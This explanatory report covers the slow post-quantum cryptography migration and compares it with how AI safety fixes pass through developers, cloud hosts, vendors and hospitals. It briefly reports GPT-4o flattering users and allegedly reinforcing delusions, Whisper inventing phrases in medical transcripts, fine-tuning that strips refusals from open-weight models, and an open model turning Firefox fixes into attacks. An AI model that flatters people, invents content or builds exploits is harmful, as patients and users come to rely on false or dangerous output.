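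Westerbaan's *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (2026) described the deployment of post-quantum certificates on the public web in May as "(nothing)". A study of 32,011 domains released in June also found none, according to Feedbagel's *Large-Scale Study Finds 0% Adoption of Post-Quantum Certificates Across 32,011 Domains* (2026).

Organisations that must use validated products have few post-quantum options. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 public FIPS 140-3 records and found 23 that covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Six of these were for hardware security modules (HSMs), the tamper-resistant devices where banks and certificate issuers keep their most important keys.

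| Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traffic to Cloudflare using post-quantum key establishment | More than two-thirds | June 2026 |
| Responding top-million websites that negotiated it | 44% | June 2026 |
| Origin servers behind Cloudflare that support it | 12.8% | September 2026 |
| Mail servers for the top million domains that support it | About 0.26% | January 2026 |
| FIPS 140-3 records covering ML-KEM or ML-DSA | 23 of 854 | December 2026 |
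| Public websites with a post-quantum certificate | None found | May and June 2026 |

### Why key establishment moved first

In TLS, a browser and a server negotiate how to establish a shared key. The browser's opening message lists the methods it supports and includes a public key for the one the server will probably choose. If the server chooses that method, they can finish in one round trip. If it chooses another method on the list, the browser has to try again, which takes a second round trip. A server that doesn't support ML-KEM chooses an elliptic-curve method instead.

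Browser makers and websites could therefore enable ML-KEM without waiting for each other. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) lists when each adopted post-quantum key establishment. Cloudflare enabled it on its servers in October 2022, using Kyber. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024, five months before NIST published the final standard. In November 2024, Chrome enabled it on Android, and Firefox enabled it on desktops. OpenSSL, a software library that many servers use for encryption, followed in April 2025, and Apple's phones and computers did so that autumn.

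No US deadline required this adoption. NIST chose Kyber in 2022, so companies knew which algorithm to prepare for, and a few of them supplied enough software and hosting to change much of the web. Helme credits the high adoption among popular sites to Cloudflare and Google, which turned the new method on by default. Adoption has been slower on origin servers because thousands of separate operators and hosting companies run them.

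The change took more than switching a default setting. Google first tried post-quantum key establishment in Chrome in 2016. In a later trial with Cloudflare, connections broke for a small but significant share of users. The browser's opening message had almost always fitted into a single network packet, and the makers of some firewalls and load balancers had assumed it always would. A public key for today's standard method is 1,216 bytes long, compared with 32 for the elliptic curve alone, so the message needs a second packet. Google had to persuade vendors to fix their products. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would probably have started its rollout five years earlier without these faults.

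Cloudflare had the same problem with origin servers. In an earlier test, about 0.34% of them failed when Cloudflare's opening message contained a post-quantum key. For years it therefore sent the elliptic-curve key first and waited for capable servers to ask for the post-quantum one. It now tests every origin daily, separately from customers' traffic, and sends the post-quantum key first only where the server and the network in between can handle it. Cloudflare applies each change to a small share of a site's traffic at first and reverses it if retries increase. About 33% of the first million or so domains in this scheme now prefer post-quantum key establishment, and Ahmad and colleagues say that the domains' owners did not have to configure anything.

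### The dispute over hybrids

Nearly all of this traffic uses X25519MLKEM768, which combines ML-KEM-768 with the elliptic-curve method X25519. The browser sends a public key for each. The server replies with its own elliptic-curve key and an ML-KEM ciphertext. Both sides derive the encryption key from the two resulting secrets, so an attacker has to recover both.

Red Sift's *Post quantum key establishment ten years later* lists two other hybrids for TLS, one that uses the curve P-256 and one that combines P-384 with ML-KEM-1024. Military buyers can't rely on the web's usual choice, because the NSA's list for national security systems includes only ML-KEM-1024.

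The NSA trusts the algorithms on its list enough not to require hybrids. It argues that hybrids make products more complicated and that users will have to migrate again when they eventually remove the older algorithm. It permits hybrids where a protocol cannot work without them.

European agencies have generally been more cautious about the new algorithms. France's ANSSI and Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, have recommended hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with an established method. The Netherlands recommends hybrids for TLS and accepts Classic McEliece and FrodoKEM as well as ML-KEM, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Britain's NCSC takes a middle position, accepting hybrids as a temporary step but preferring to end up with post-quantum algorithms alone.

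For key establishment on the web, the evidence favors the European position. After the attack on SIKE, the elliptic-curve half of Google and Cloudflare's trial hybrid still protected their users' traffic. New software also has bugs. Cloudflare's Kyber code had the timing leak that researchers reported in 2023, though the way TLS uses Kyber prevented attackers from exploiting it. Including the elliptic-curve half adds 32 bytes in each direction and takes a small amount of computing time.

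A hybrid, however, helps only when an attacker can break ML-KEM, or a faulty implementation of it, but cannot yet break the elliptic curve. It would not help against the attack on structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026, because that attack needs a quantum computer, and a machine able to run it could break X25519 far more easily. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are weaker than people thought, the protection is also less reliable, because X25519 uses one.

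Some engineers think the older half would remain useful for a while even after the first CRQC. Josefsson (2026), in the mailing-list thread *FATT Chance*, objected to treating security as all or nothing, since the first CRQC would not reveal every elliptic-curve key on its first day. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare similarly expects early quantum attackers to go after the most valuable keys, because their machines will be scarce and expensive.

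The case for hybrids is weaker for signatures, because an issuer can replace a certificate when its algorithm starts to look weak, whereas an attacker can store a ciphertext for decades. Westerbaan would still have preferred a hybrid of ML-DSA-44 and P-256 for web certificates, because it would satisfy both sides, but he concluded that engineers would not agree on it and that ML-DSA-44 alone was the safest choice for compatibility.

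### Why signatures lag

Post-quantum key exchange needs new software at the two ends of a connection, while post-quantum certificates also need support from the companies and devices that certify the identity of those ends. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, found the same division, with key exchange already shipping in products and signatures lagging behind.

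#### The size of one connection

When a browser visits Cloudflare's website for the first time, it receives five signatures and two public keys:

1. A certificate authority, the company that issues certificates, signs an intermediate certificate.
2. The holder of the intermediate certificate signs the website's certificate.
3. The website signs the record of the current connection, which proves that it holds the private key for its certificate.
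4. Two public logs each sign a receipt showing that they have recorded the website's certificate, so that others can notice if an issuer gives one to an impostor.

The public keys are those in the intermediate certificate and the website's certificate. The browser already has the keys of the certificate authority and the logs.

An ECDSA signature and public key on the curve P-256 are 64 bytes each, while an ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes and its public key is 1,312 bytes.

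| Item | Number | ECDSA P-256 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 5 | 320 bytes | 12,100 bytes |
| Public keys | 2 | 128 bytes | 2,624 bytes |
| Total | 7 | 448 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The post-quantum total is about 33 times as large. Cloudflare estimates the increase at roughly 15 kB per connection, which would use only 0.5% of its network capacity at about 18 million new connections per second.

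Users would notice the extra data from post-quantum signatures more than Cloudflare would. Servers sent a median total of 8.1 kB on the new connections Cloudflare measured, and the new signatures would nearly triple that. In a 2021 experiment, Cloudflare found that an extra 9 kB slowed connection setup by about 15%, and that some browsers and network devices had trouble with certificate chains above 10 kB. Chrome's developers want to keep the slowdown below 10% and report that post-quantum key establishment has already added 4%.

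Amazon researchers argued in 2024 that this matters little, because a typical connection goes on to carry hundreds of kilobytes. However, only 15.5% of the connections Cloudflare examined carried more than 100 kB. Cloudflare acknowledges that bytes are only a rough guide to how slow a page feels.

Google and Cloudflare are testing a design called Merkle Tree Certificates that avoids most of the extra data from post-quantum signatures. An issuer puts a large batch of certificates into a tree of hashes and signs only the top. Each website sends the few hashes that connect its certificate to the top, and a browser that already has the signed top can check them. With 32-byte hashes, a batch of 2^25 (about 34 million) certificates needs a proof of 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. The website's public key and its one remaining signature bring the total to about 4.5 kB. A browser without a recent copy of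 the top would still need the longer form of the certificate.

Some other protocols have even less room for large signatures. DNS, the internet's address system, usually sends each answer in a single packet of no more than about 1,200 bytes, and one ML-DSA-44 signature is twice that size. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC* describes the company's support for checking ML-DSA signatures on DNS records, but domain owners still have to start using them.

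#### A longer chain of suppliers

Before a certificate authority can issue ML-DSA certificates to the public, its hardware security modules must support the algorithm and auditors must approve the modules. The association of browser makers and certificate issuers must also change its rules, and the browser makers must agree to trust the certificates.

Engineers also took longer to agree on the details of certificates. They settled early on X25519MLKEM768 for key establishment on the web, but Westerbaan lists 45 possible algorithms or combinations for certificates, and two certificates with different algorithms don't help a browser that supports neither. The IETF, which writes internet protocols, took almost a year to settle two questions about ML-DSA alone, one of which was how to store a private key. Nearly everyone thought a 32-byte seed was the best format, but some vendors had already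 made keys and thrown away the seeds, so the IETF allowed three formats.

Websites will need both an old and a new certificate as long as some visitors have old browsers. Westerbaan notes that installing even two certificates is difficult on many servers. He expected wide deployment to begin in early 2027.

#### The problem of turning the old algorithm off

A post-quantum certificate does not stop forgery by itself. Suppose a bank installs an ML-DSA certificate and keeps its ECDSA one for older browsers. An attacker with a CRQC could intercept a customer's connection, forge an ECDSA certificate for the bank and present only that one. The customer's browser would accept it, because it still has to accept ECDSA certificates from other websites.

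Browsers could remember which websites have promised to use post-quantum certificates, but this would not protect someone on their first visit, and a site that moved to a host without such certificates would stop working. Westerbaan describes another approach, in which public logs would let people detect a suspicious old-style certificate after it was issued. The complete fix is for browsers to reject the old algorithms, which they cannot do until nearly every website has switched.

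Hardware roots of trust add further delay because the code that checks the first signature when a device starts is permanent. The chip's maker often fixes the public key for that check, or a hash of the key, in the chip too. An attacker who could forge that signature could replace everything that loads afterwards. Preventing this requires the maker to design a new chip and customers to buy it.

### What GAO found in federal agencies

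GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the most detailed public account of their preparations for post-quantum cryptography on 6 October 2026. It drew three preparatory practices from Office of Management and Budget guidance, then examined 24 large agencies' cryptographic inventories, funding assessments and other plans. None of the agencies had fully carried out the practices.

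GAO gives three main reasons. Agencies lacked people who understood cryptography, procedures for making inventories and estimating how much money the migration would need, and plans for testing post-quantum products. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two partly agreed, and seven took no position. One rejected three of the four recommendations it received.

GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, then spent a year preparing a public version with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The audit shows how unprepared agencies were three years after they first had to inventory their cryptography. It predates the White House's June 2026 cryptography order, which directed each agency to name someone to lead its migration, so it cannot show whether the order has helped.

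The missing funding assessments also weaken the government's cost estimate. In July 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That is roughly $650 million a year, a small part of federal spending on information technology. Much of the cost will come from replacing equipment that agencies cannot update, and an agency without a good inventory does not know how much such equipment it owns. No comparable total exists for private companies.

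Agencies are also limited by what vendors sell. The cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of product types for which post-quantum versions are widely available, including cloud platforms, web browsers, web servers and disk encryption. It lists routers, firewalls, email, databases, hardware security modules and the systems that manage logins as still in transition, so many buyers will have to wait for post-quantum versions of these. Cloudflare interprets the guidance to mean that organisations should buy only post-quantum versions of the product types where they are widely available.

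Even a finished product may not reach an agency quickly. OpenSSL released its post-quantum version in April 2025, and the matching validation certificate came 19 months later. Hurst points out that some manufacturers build OpenSSL into their programs. Updating the server's copy of OpenSSL doesn't change these programs, so customers have to wait for the manufacturer to release a version with the validated code.

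### Payments, industrial equipment and small devices

Browsers update themselves every few weeks, but a controller in a power station or water plant may run for 20 years. Its owner may be able to stop the plant for maintenance only once a year. The June cryptography order directs federal agencies to help the owners of critical infrastructure but sets no deadline for them.

When a bank approves a card purchase online, it usually checks a code that the card's chip computed with a key the bank also holds. Quantum computers threaten this shared-key cryptography much less than public-key signatures, which matter when a terminal checks the card itself, for example on a train with no connection. Card chips traditionally return at most 256 bytes in each reply, so a single ML-DSA-44 signature would need ten replies, and passengers at a ticket barrier expect to wait less than a second. New cards are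 of little use until terminals support them, and merchants keep terminals for years. Old terminals caused Worldpay's trouble with SHA-1 in 2016.

Small wireless devices face a similar limit. On LoRaWAN, a long-range radio network for sensors, a device using the slowest setting in Europe can send only 51 bytes at a time. A post-quantum signature on a meter reading would take 48 messages to send. Signing a software update is much less of a problem, because the update is already far longer than the signature. Designers may do best to use shared-key cryptography for readings and keep post-quantum signatures for updates.

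Many cheap controllers also lack the roughly 50 kB of working memory that ordinary code needs to make ML-DSA signatures. Researchers have written code that needs less than 10 kB but signs more slowly. New products can use this code, but a device already in the field can get it only if the manufacturer is still in business and willing to test an update.

### Inventories and cryptographic agility

US policy starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses vulnerable cryptography, and GAO treats the lack of one as a sign of poor preparation. Several engineers who have carried out migrations disagree that the inventory should come first. Schaumann (2026), in *Get in Loser, We're Upgrading the Internet!*, a talk about the migration at the content network Akamai, promised his audience there would be no "Step 1: build your cryptographic inventory".

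In 2023, Cloudflare told every engineering team to stop work, find the connections its products relied on and upgrade them. Many teams spent time checking, only to find that routine software updates had already made the upgrades. Cloudflare now suggests ranking systems by how much damage a break in their encryption would cause, and fixing easy cases as they turn up. It warns that a complete list of the algorithms in use takes so long to produce that it may be out of date when it is finished. Such a list also leaves out systems that should encrypt their data but don't, and it may not show what a key protects.

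This is good advice for web traffic, where an update usually solves the problem and the old data is at risk now. It is less helpful for meeting a date after which an agency may no longer use RSA at all. To show that it has finished, the agency must also know about the forgotten server and the badge reader. A sensible order is to upgrade exposed connections straight away while continuing the inventory, starting the inventory with long-lived keys and hardware.

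Surveys suggest that many companies have no one leading their post-quantum migration or have not fully assessed their exposure to quantum attack. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by Axiad. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a survey by the certificate company Sectigo in which 38% of respondents had fully assessed their exposure. The figure was 14% in 2025, but Sectigo surveyed a different group that year, so the difference may not be progress. Axiad and Sectigo both sell products to organisations worried about these problems.

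In Sectigo's survey, only 4% of respondents said they had fully automated certificate management. Automation is the part of cryptographic agility that most organisations will soon need anyway. In March 2026 the longest permitted lifetime of a public web certificate fell from 398 days to 200. It will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. A website operator who used to replace a certificate by hand once a year will then have to do so about eight times a year. Once software handles renewal, moving to ML-DSA may require little more than changing a setting. Helme found that 77% of the certificates he examined already had lifetimes of 48 to 90 days, and most of these came from issuers that automate renewal.

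Agility also has drawbacks. Every algorithm a product supports needs code and testing, and an attacker can try to force connections to use any old one that stays enabled. In 2014 researchers showed that attackers could force connections down to SSLv3, an obsolete predecessor of TLS that servers had kept for compatibility. Too much choice can also keep products from working together. Several makers of IPsec equipment, which connects private networks, shipped their own post-quantum methods before a common standard existed, and Cloudflare says this delayed IPsec's migration by years.

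The June order requires agencies to "transition" their systems but, as Cloudflare complains, does not define the word. An agency could therefore add ML-KEM to a server, leave elliptic curves enabled and report that it had finished, even though an attacker might still be able to force connections to use the older method.

### Who gains from upgrading

The incentives mostly favour adopting post-quantum key establishment. Anyone may use ML-KEM without paying, partly because NIST negotiated licences for patents that might have covered it. ML-KEM usually takes less computing time than X25519, so the main drawback is about a kilobyte of extra data in each direction. Companies such as Cloudflare can include it in every plan, even free ones, and advertise that they do.

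ML-KEM protects a connection only if both the browser and the website support it. If its visitors resembled Cloudflare's, a website that enabled ML-KEM in early 2024 would have protected about 2% of its connections, and one that did so in June 2026 would have protected about two-thirds. Each upgrade at one end therefore made upgrading the other more useful. Upgrading first had very little downside, because connections could always fall back to an elliptic curve. Westerbaan still expects it to take many years for support to pass 95%, since the remaining systems belong to people who rarely update anything.

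Early adopters of post-quantum signatures face greater drawbacks and gain less. A website that installed ML-DSA certificates today would load more slowly and gain no protection from forgery until browsers stopped accepting its old certificate. A browser maker that rejected old certificates today would cut its users off from almost the entire web. Cloudflare expects most operators to leave post-quantum certificates switched off unless they become nearly as fast as current ones. Merkle Tree Certificates could solve the speed problem. If they don't, buyers and browser makers will have to push operators to switch by setting a date for refusing the old certificates.

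## How a safety standard would reach AI developers and deployers

Most people who use post-quantum key establishment got it through a browser update, without noticing. AI also has a few suppliers whose decisions affect millions of users, but a safety improvement to a model often passes through several organisations before it reaches them, and any of those organisations can weaken it.

### From a developer to a hospital ward

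Many hospitals use AI to turn recorded consultations into written notes. Suppose a developer finds that its model guesses at unclear audio, so that a muffled "15 milligrams" becomes "50 milligrams" in the note. The developer trains the next version to leave unclear doses blank and flag the gap.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper contained whole phrases nobody had said. OpenAI had advised against using the model in "high-risk domains", but the Associated Press reported the same year that some 30,000 clinicians used a transcription tool that the medical software company Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool erased the original recordings, so doctors could not check their notes against them.

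The corrected model must pass through three more organisations. The cloud host must offer the new version and may keep the old one available for months. The software vendor chooses which version to use and writes the standing instructions the model receives with every recording. An instruction to "always produce a complete note" could undo much of the developer's work. The vendor also designs the screen and might hide the flag to make the note look tidier.

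The hospital can require the flag in its contract, or switch it off if doctors complain. Even if it stays on, doctors may ignore it. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of their software's drug-safety alerts.

| Link | Can apply the change by | Can weaken it by | Can ignore it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and releasing a new version | Making a later version flag less often | Leaving the fault alone |
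| Cloud host | Offering the new version and moving customers to it | Delaying the move for some customers | Offering only the old version |
| Software vendor | Switching versions and displaying the flag | Telling the model to fill every gap | Using the old version until the host withdraws it |
| Hospital | Requiring the flag and training staff to act on it | Switching the flag off | Letting doctors sign notes unread |

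When Chrome connects to one of Cloudflare's servers, the two programs automatically use the post-quantum method, ML-KEM, if both support it. If they derive different keys, the connection fails. The website's owner can't weaken ML-KEM with a badly worded instruction, and the person browsing has nothing to read or click. Cloudflare can also count the connections that use ML-KEM, whereas an AI developer usually can't tell whether a hospital's notes have improved, because it doesn't know the correct doses.

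### Where one supplier can move many customers

AI has some equivalents of Chrome and Cloudflare. A handful of developers make the most capable models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 60% of the cloud infrastructure market. A developer that hosts its own model can change the filters for all its customers on the same day.

Governments can use this concentration too. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank. That order had to reach only one company, whereas an order to stop using RSA would have to reach everyone who runs a server.

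Suppliers also move customers by retiring old models. AI companies call a model "deprecated" once they have announced its retirement, and customers usually then have a few months to switch to another. OpenAI promises different notice periods for different kinds of model, and may shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. DigitalOcean, a cloud host that offers other companies' models, gives 14 days.

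| Provider and type of model | Stated notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months | GPT Image 2: announced 10 November 2026, ends 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber: announced 5 November 2026, ends 1 February 2027 |
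| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | |

These periods are far shorter than the five years NIST allows between deprecating RSA and disallowing it. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. A safeguard built into every new model could therefore reach all of a developer's hosted customers in a little over a year, even if none of them asked for it.

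However, Anthropic retires models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones, so a retirement moves customers to a newer model whether or not it is safer. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only on platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own dates, so two hospitals using the same model can lose access to it at different times.

Software vendors handle model retirements in different ways. Make, whose customers link online services into automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date, and left customers to choose a replacement. Microsoft planned to upgrade some customers of its hosted GPT-4o automatically from 9 March 2026, three weeks before it withdrew the model, according to the tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Automatic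 upgrades are closer to what browsers do, but they could leave a medical software vendor's product running on a model the vendor had never tested.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Those who objected told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

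Safety was one argument for removing GPT-4o. The model tended to flatter people and agree with them, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits alleged that it had reinforced users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But many of those users just found it useful or enjoyable, and a provider that dismissed every complaint as a symptom of that problem would miss real faults in the replacement.

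On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth. It did not mention safety as a reason. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them built their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

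OpenAI also let businesses and schools keep using the model in customised chatbots until April, and software companies can still use it through its programming interface (API).

| Where customers used GPT-4o | Final date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| Microsoft's hosting, standard deployments | 31 March 2026 |
| Customised chatbots for businesses and schools | 3 April 2026 |
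| Microsoft's hosting, other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI was the sole supplier of GPT-4o and had full control of it, but still found it hard to retire the model on one date. GPT-4o remained in other products for 11 months after most ChatGPT users had lost access. If its manner was dangerous, people using those products were still exposed to it, and they may not have known which model they were talking to. OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice in October 2026, half the minimum it now states for generally available models.

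### Inventories and replacement models

A hospital can't respond to the retirement of an AI model, or to a safety warning about one, if it doesn't know which models it depends on. Many organisations had a similar problem in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of software hidden inside thousands of products. Some organisations spent weeks searching their systems for Log4j.

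Two widely used formats for listing software components now also cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. An entry for the hospital's note-taking tool might record the exact model version, the cloud host, the vendor's standing instructions, the filters and the person responsible. If the developer announced that one version transcribed doses incorrectly, the hospital could find every affected department in an afternoon.

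Developers can supply part of this list. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their use, broken down by model, and programs can get a model's shutdown date from OpenAI's API. But the vendor holds the account, so the hospital has to get this information from the vendor. US agencies have published lists of their AI uses, with more than 1,700 entries in 2024, but knowing that an agency uses AI to summarise documents doesn't reveal which model it uses.

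An inventory makes a model easier to find but not safer. It also goes out of date quickly, as cryptographic inventories do, especially if the host upgrades models automatically.

The AI counterpart of cryptographic agility is the vendor's ability to replace a product's model without rebuilding the rest. This protects the hospital if the model is suddenly retired, and it lets the vendor replace a model with a known fault. But a new model can change the content of every note, whereas moving from an elliptic curve to ML-KEM leaves the content of a message unchanged.

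Even an upgrade from the same developer can break software that uses the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the later version put extra formatting marks around the code. Many of the programs were still correct, but software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

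Suppliers sometimes change the controls too. "Temperature" is a setting that affects how randomly a model chooses words. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which rejects any request that includes it. A vendor that had used a low temperature to keep its notes consistent must now try to get the same effect with written instructions and check whether they work.

The vendor has to repeat the tests for each use, because a model that summarises a routine check-up well may be poor at recording a psychiatric interview or a child's dose. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no errors (the rule of three). With 60 days' notice, they would have to check 50 notes a day, and with 14 days' notice, more than 200. At five minutes per note, testing each use would take 250 hours.

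Short notice before an old model is shut down spreads a safety improvement faster but leaves customers less time to check whether the new model has introduced other faults. A host could reduce this conflict by keeping the old version available, with urgent fixes, to customers who are still testing the new one. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which may suit a large vendor but is probably too expensive for a small clinic.

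### Copies that no supplier can recall

These schedules don't apply to downloaded models. OpenAI will withdraw its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027, but it published Whisper's weights in 2022, and anyone with a copy can keep using it.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also change it. Developers train these models to refuse some dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove that behaviour, usually with far less computing power than the original training took. Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive such changes but have not found a dependable one. A standard can require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, but after publication the developer can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

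A hospital with a permanent copy can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes, and patients' recordings need not leave the building. But the hospital takes on work that a host would otherwise do, including monitoring for misuse and installing fixes.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the gap on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used scores from a third-party index and found that GLM 5.2, the best open-weight model of mid-2026, was 3.4 months behind. The gap had been close to ten months in December 2024.

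Open models may lag further behind on tasks that developers could not prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

If a safety standard applied only to hosted models, it might therefore keep a dangerous ability from determined users for a few months. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws, much as they are meant to under the early access arrangements with the US government. But attackers with open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates reached users, at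 a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Suppliers still have some influence over open-weight models. The largest models need several expensive processors, so many organisations rent access to them from a cloud host, which can add filters or close an account. This influence shrinks as smaller models improve, and a host in another country may follow different rules.

### The cost of going first

A website that enables ML-KEM protects its own visitors with very little burden to itself. AI safety measures can be much more burdensome. A filter may block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July, and testing can delay a product. Much of the benefit of these measures may also go to people who never bought the product.

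A developer might not adopt a safeguard that benefits society if it would pay for only a small share of the harm prevented. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent an average of $500 million in harm, for a net gain to society of $400 million. If the developer would pay for only 10% of that harm, the safeguard would save it $50 million, half of what it spent. The developer would come out ahead only if it had to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

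Competition also makes a safety standard harder to adopt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

#### The dropped pause commitment

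Anthropic had tried to accept some of this cost alone. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, and note that these frameworks informed the laws in California, New York and the EU. A voluntary practice can therefore spread among developers, at least when it consists mainly of publishing a policy.

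Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment had always been conditional, because it allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but made protection of model weights against state-level thieves a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund came to think an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They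 still worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release unacceptably risky models, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic makes some conditional promises in the new policy. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their protections and delay its own models until it does. If it has a clear lead, it will delay its models as needed to make that case itself. In principle, such promises could work like support for ML-KEM, where each participant's adoption makes the next one's easier. But a web server can tell at once whether a browser supports ML-KEM, while a developer has no comparably reliable way to verify a rival's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack enough information. It had revised the policy four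 more times by 8 July.

#### The training delay

Anthropic did slow down later that year, without a binding commitment. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment.

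Delaying pretraining by six weeks puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half the lead.

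Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence that a modest delay need not frighten shareholders, since the same essay contained other news and investors may have expected a longer delay.

Six weeks may be too short to make much difference to everyone else. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the step but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so even a company that favours a longer wait has adopted a much shorter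 one.

#### The antitrust suit

Developers could share the cost by agreeing to slow down together, but that may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an unlawful agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The alleged harm is that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

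The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. If courts accept the plaintiffs' argument, companies may be unable to lawfully agree to a delay that none of them wants to undertake alone.

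Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

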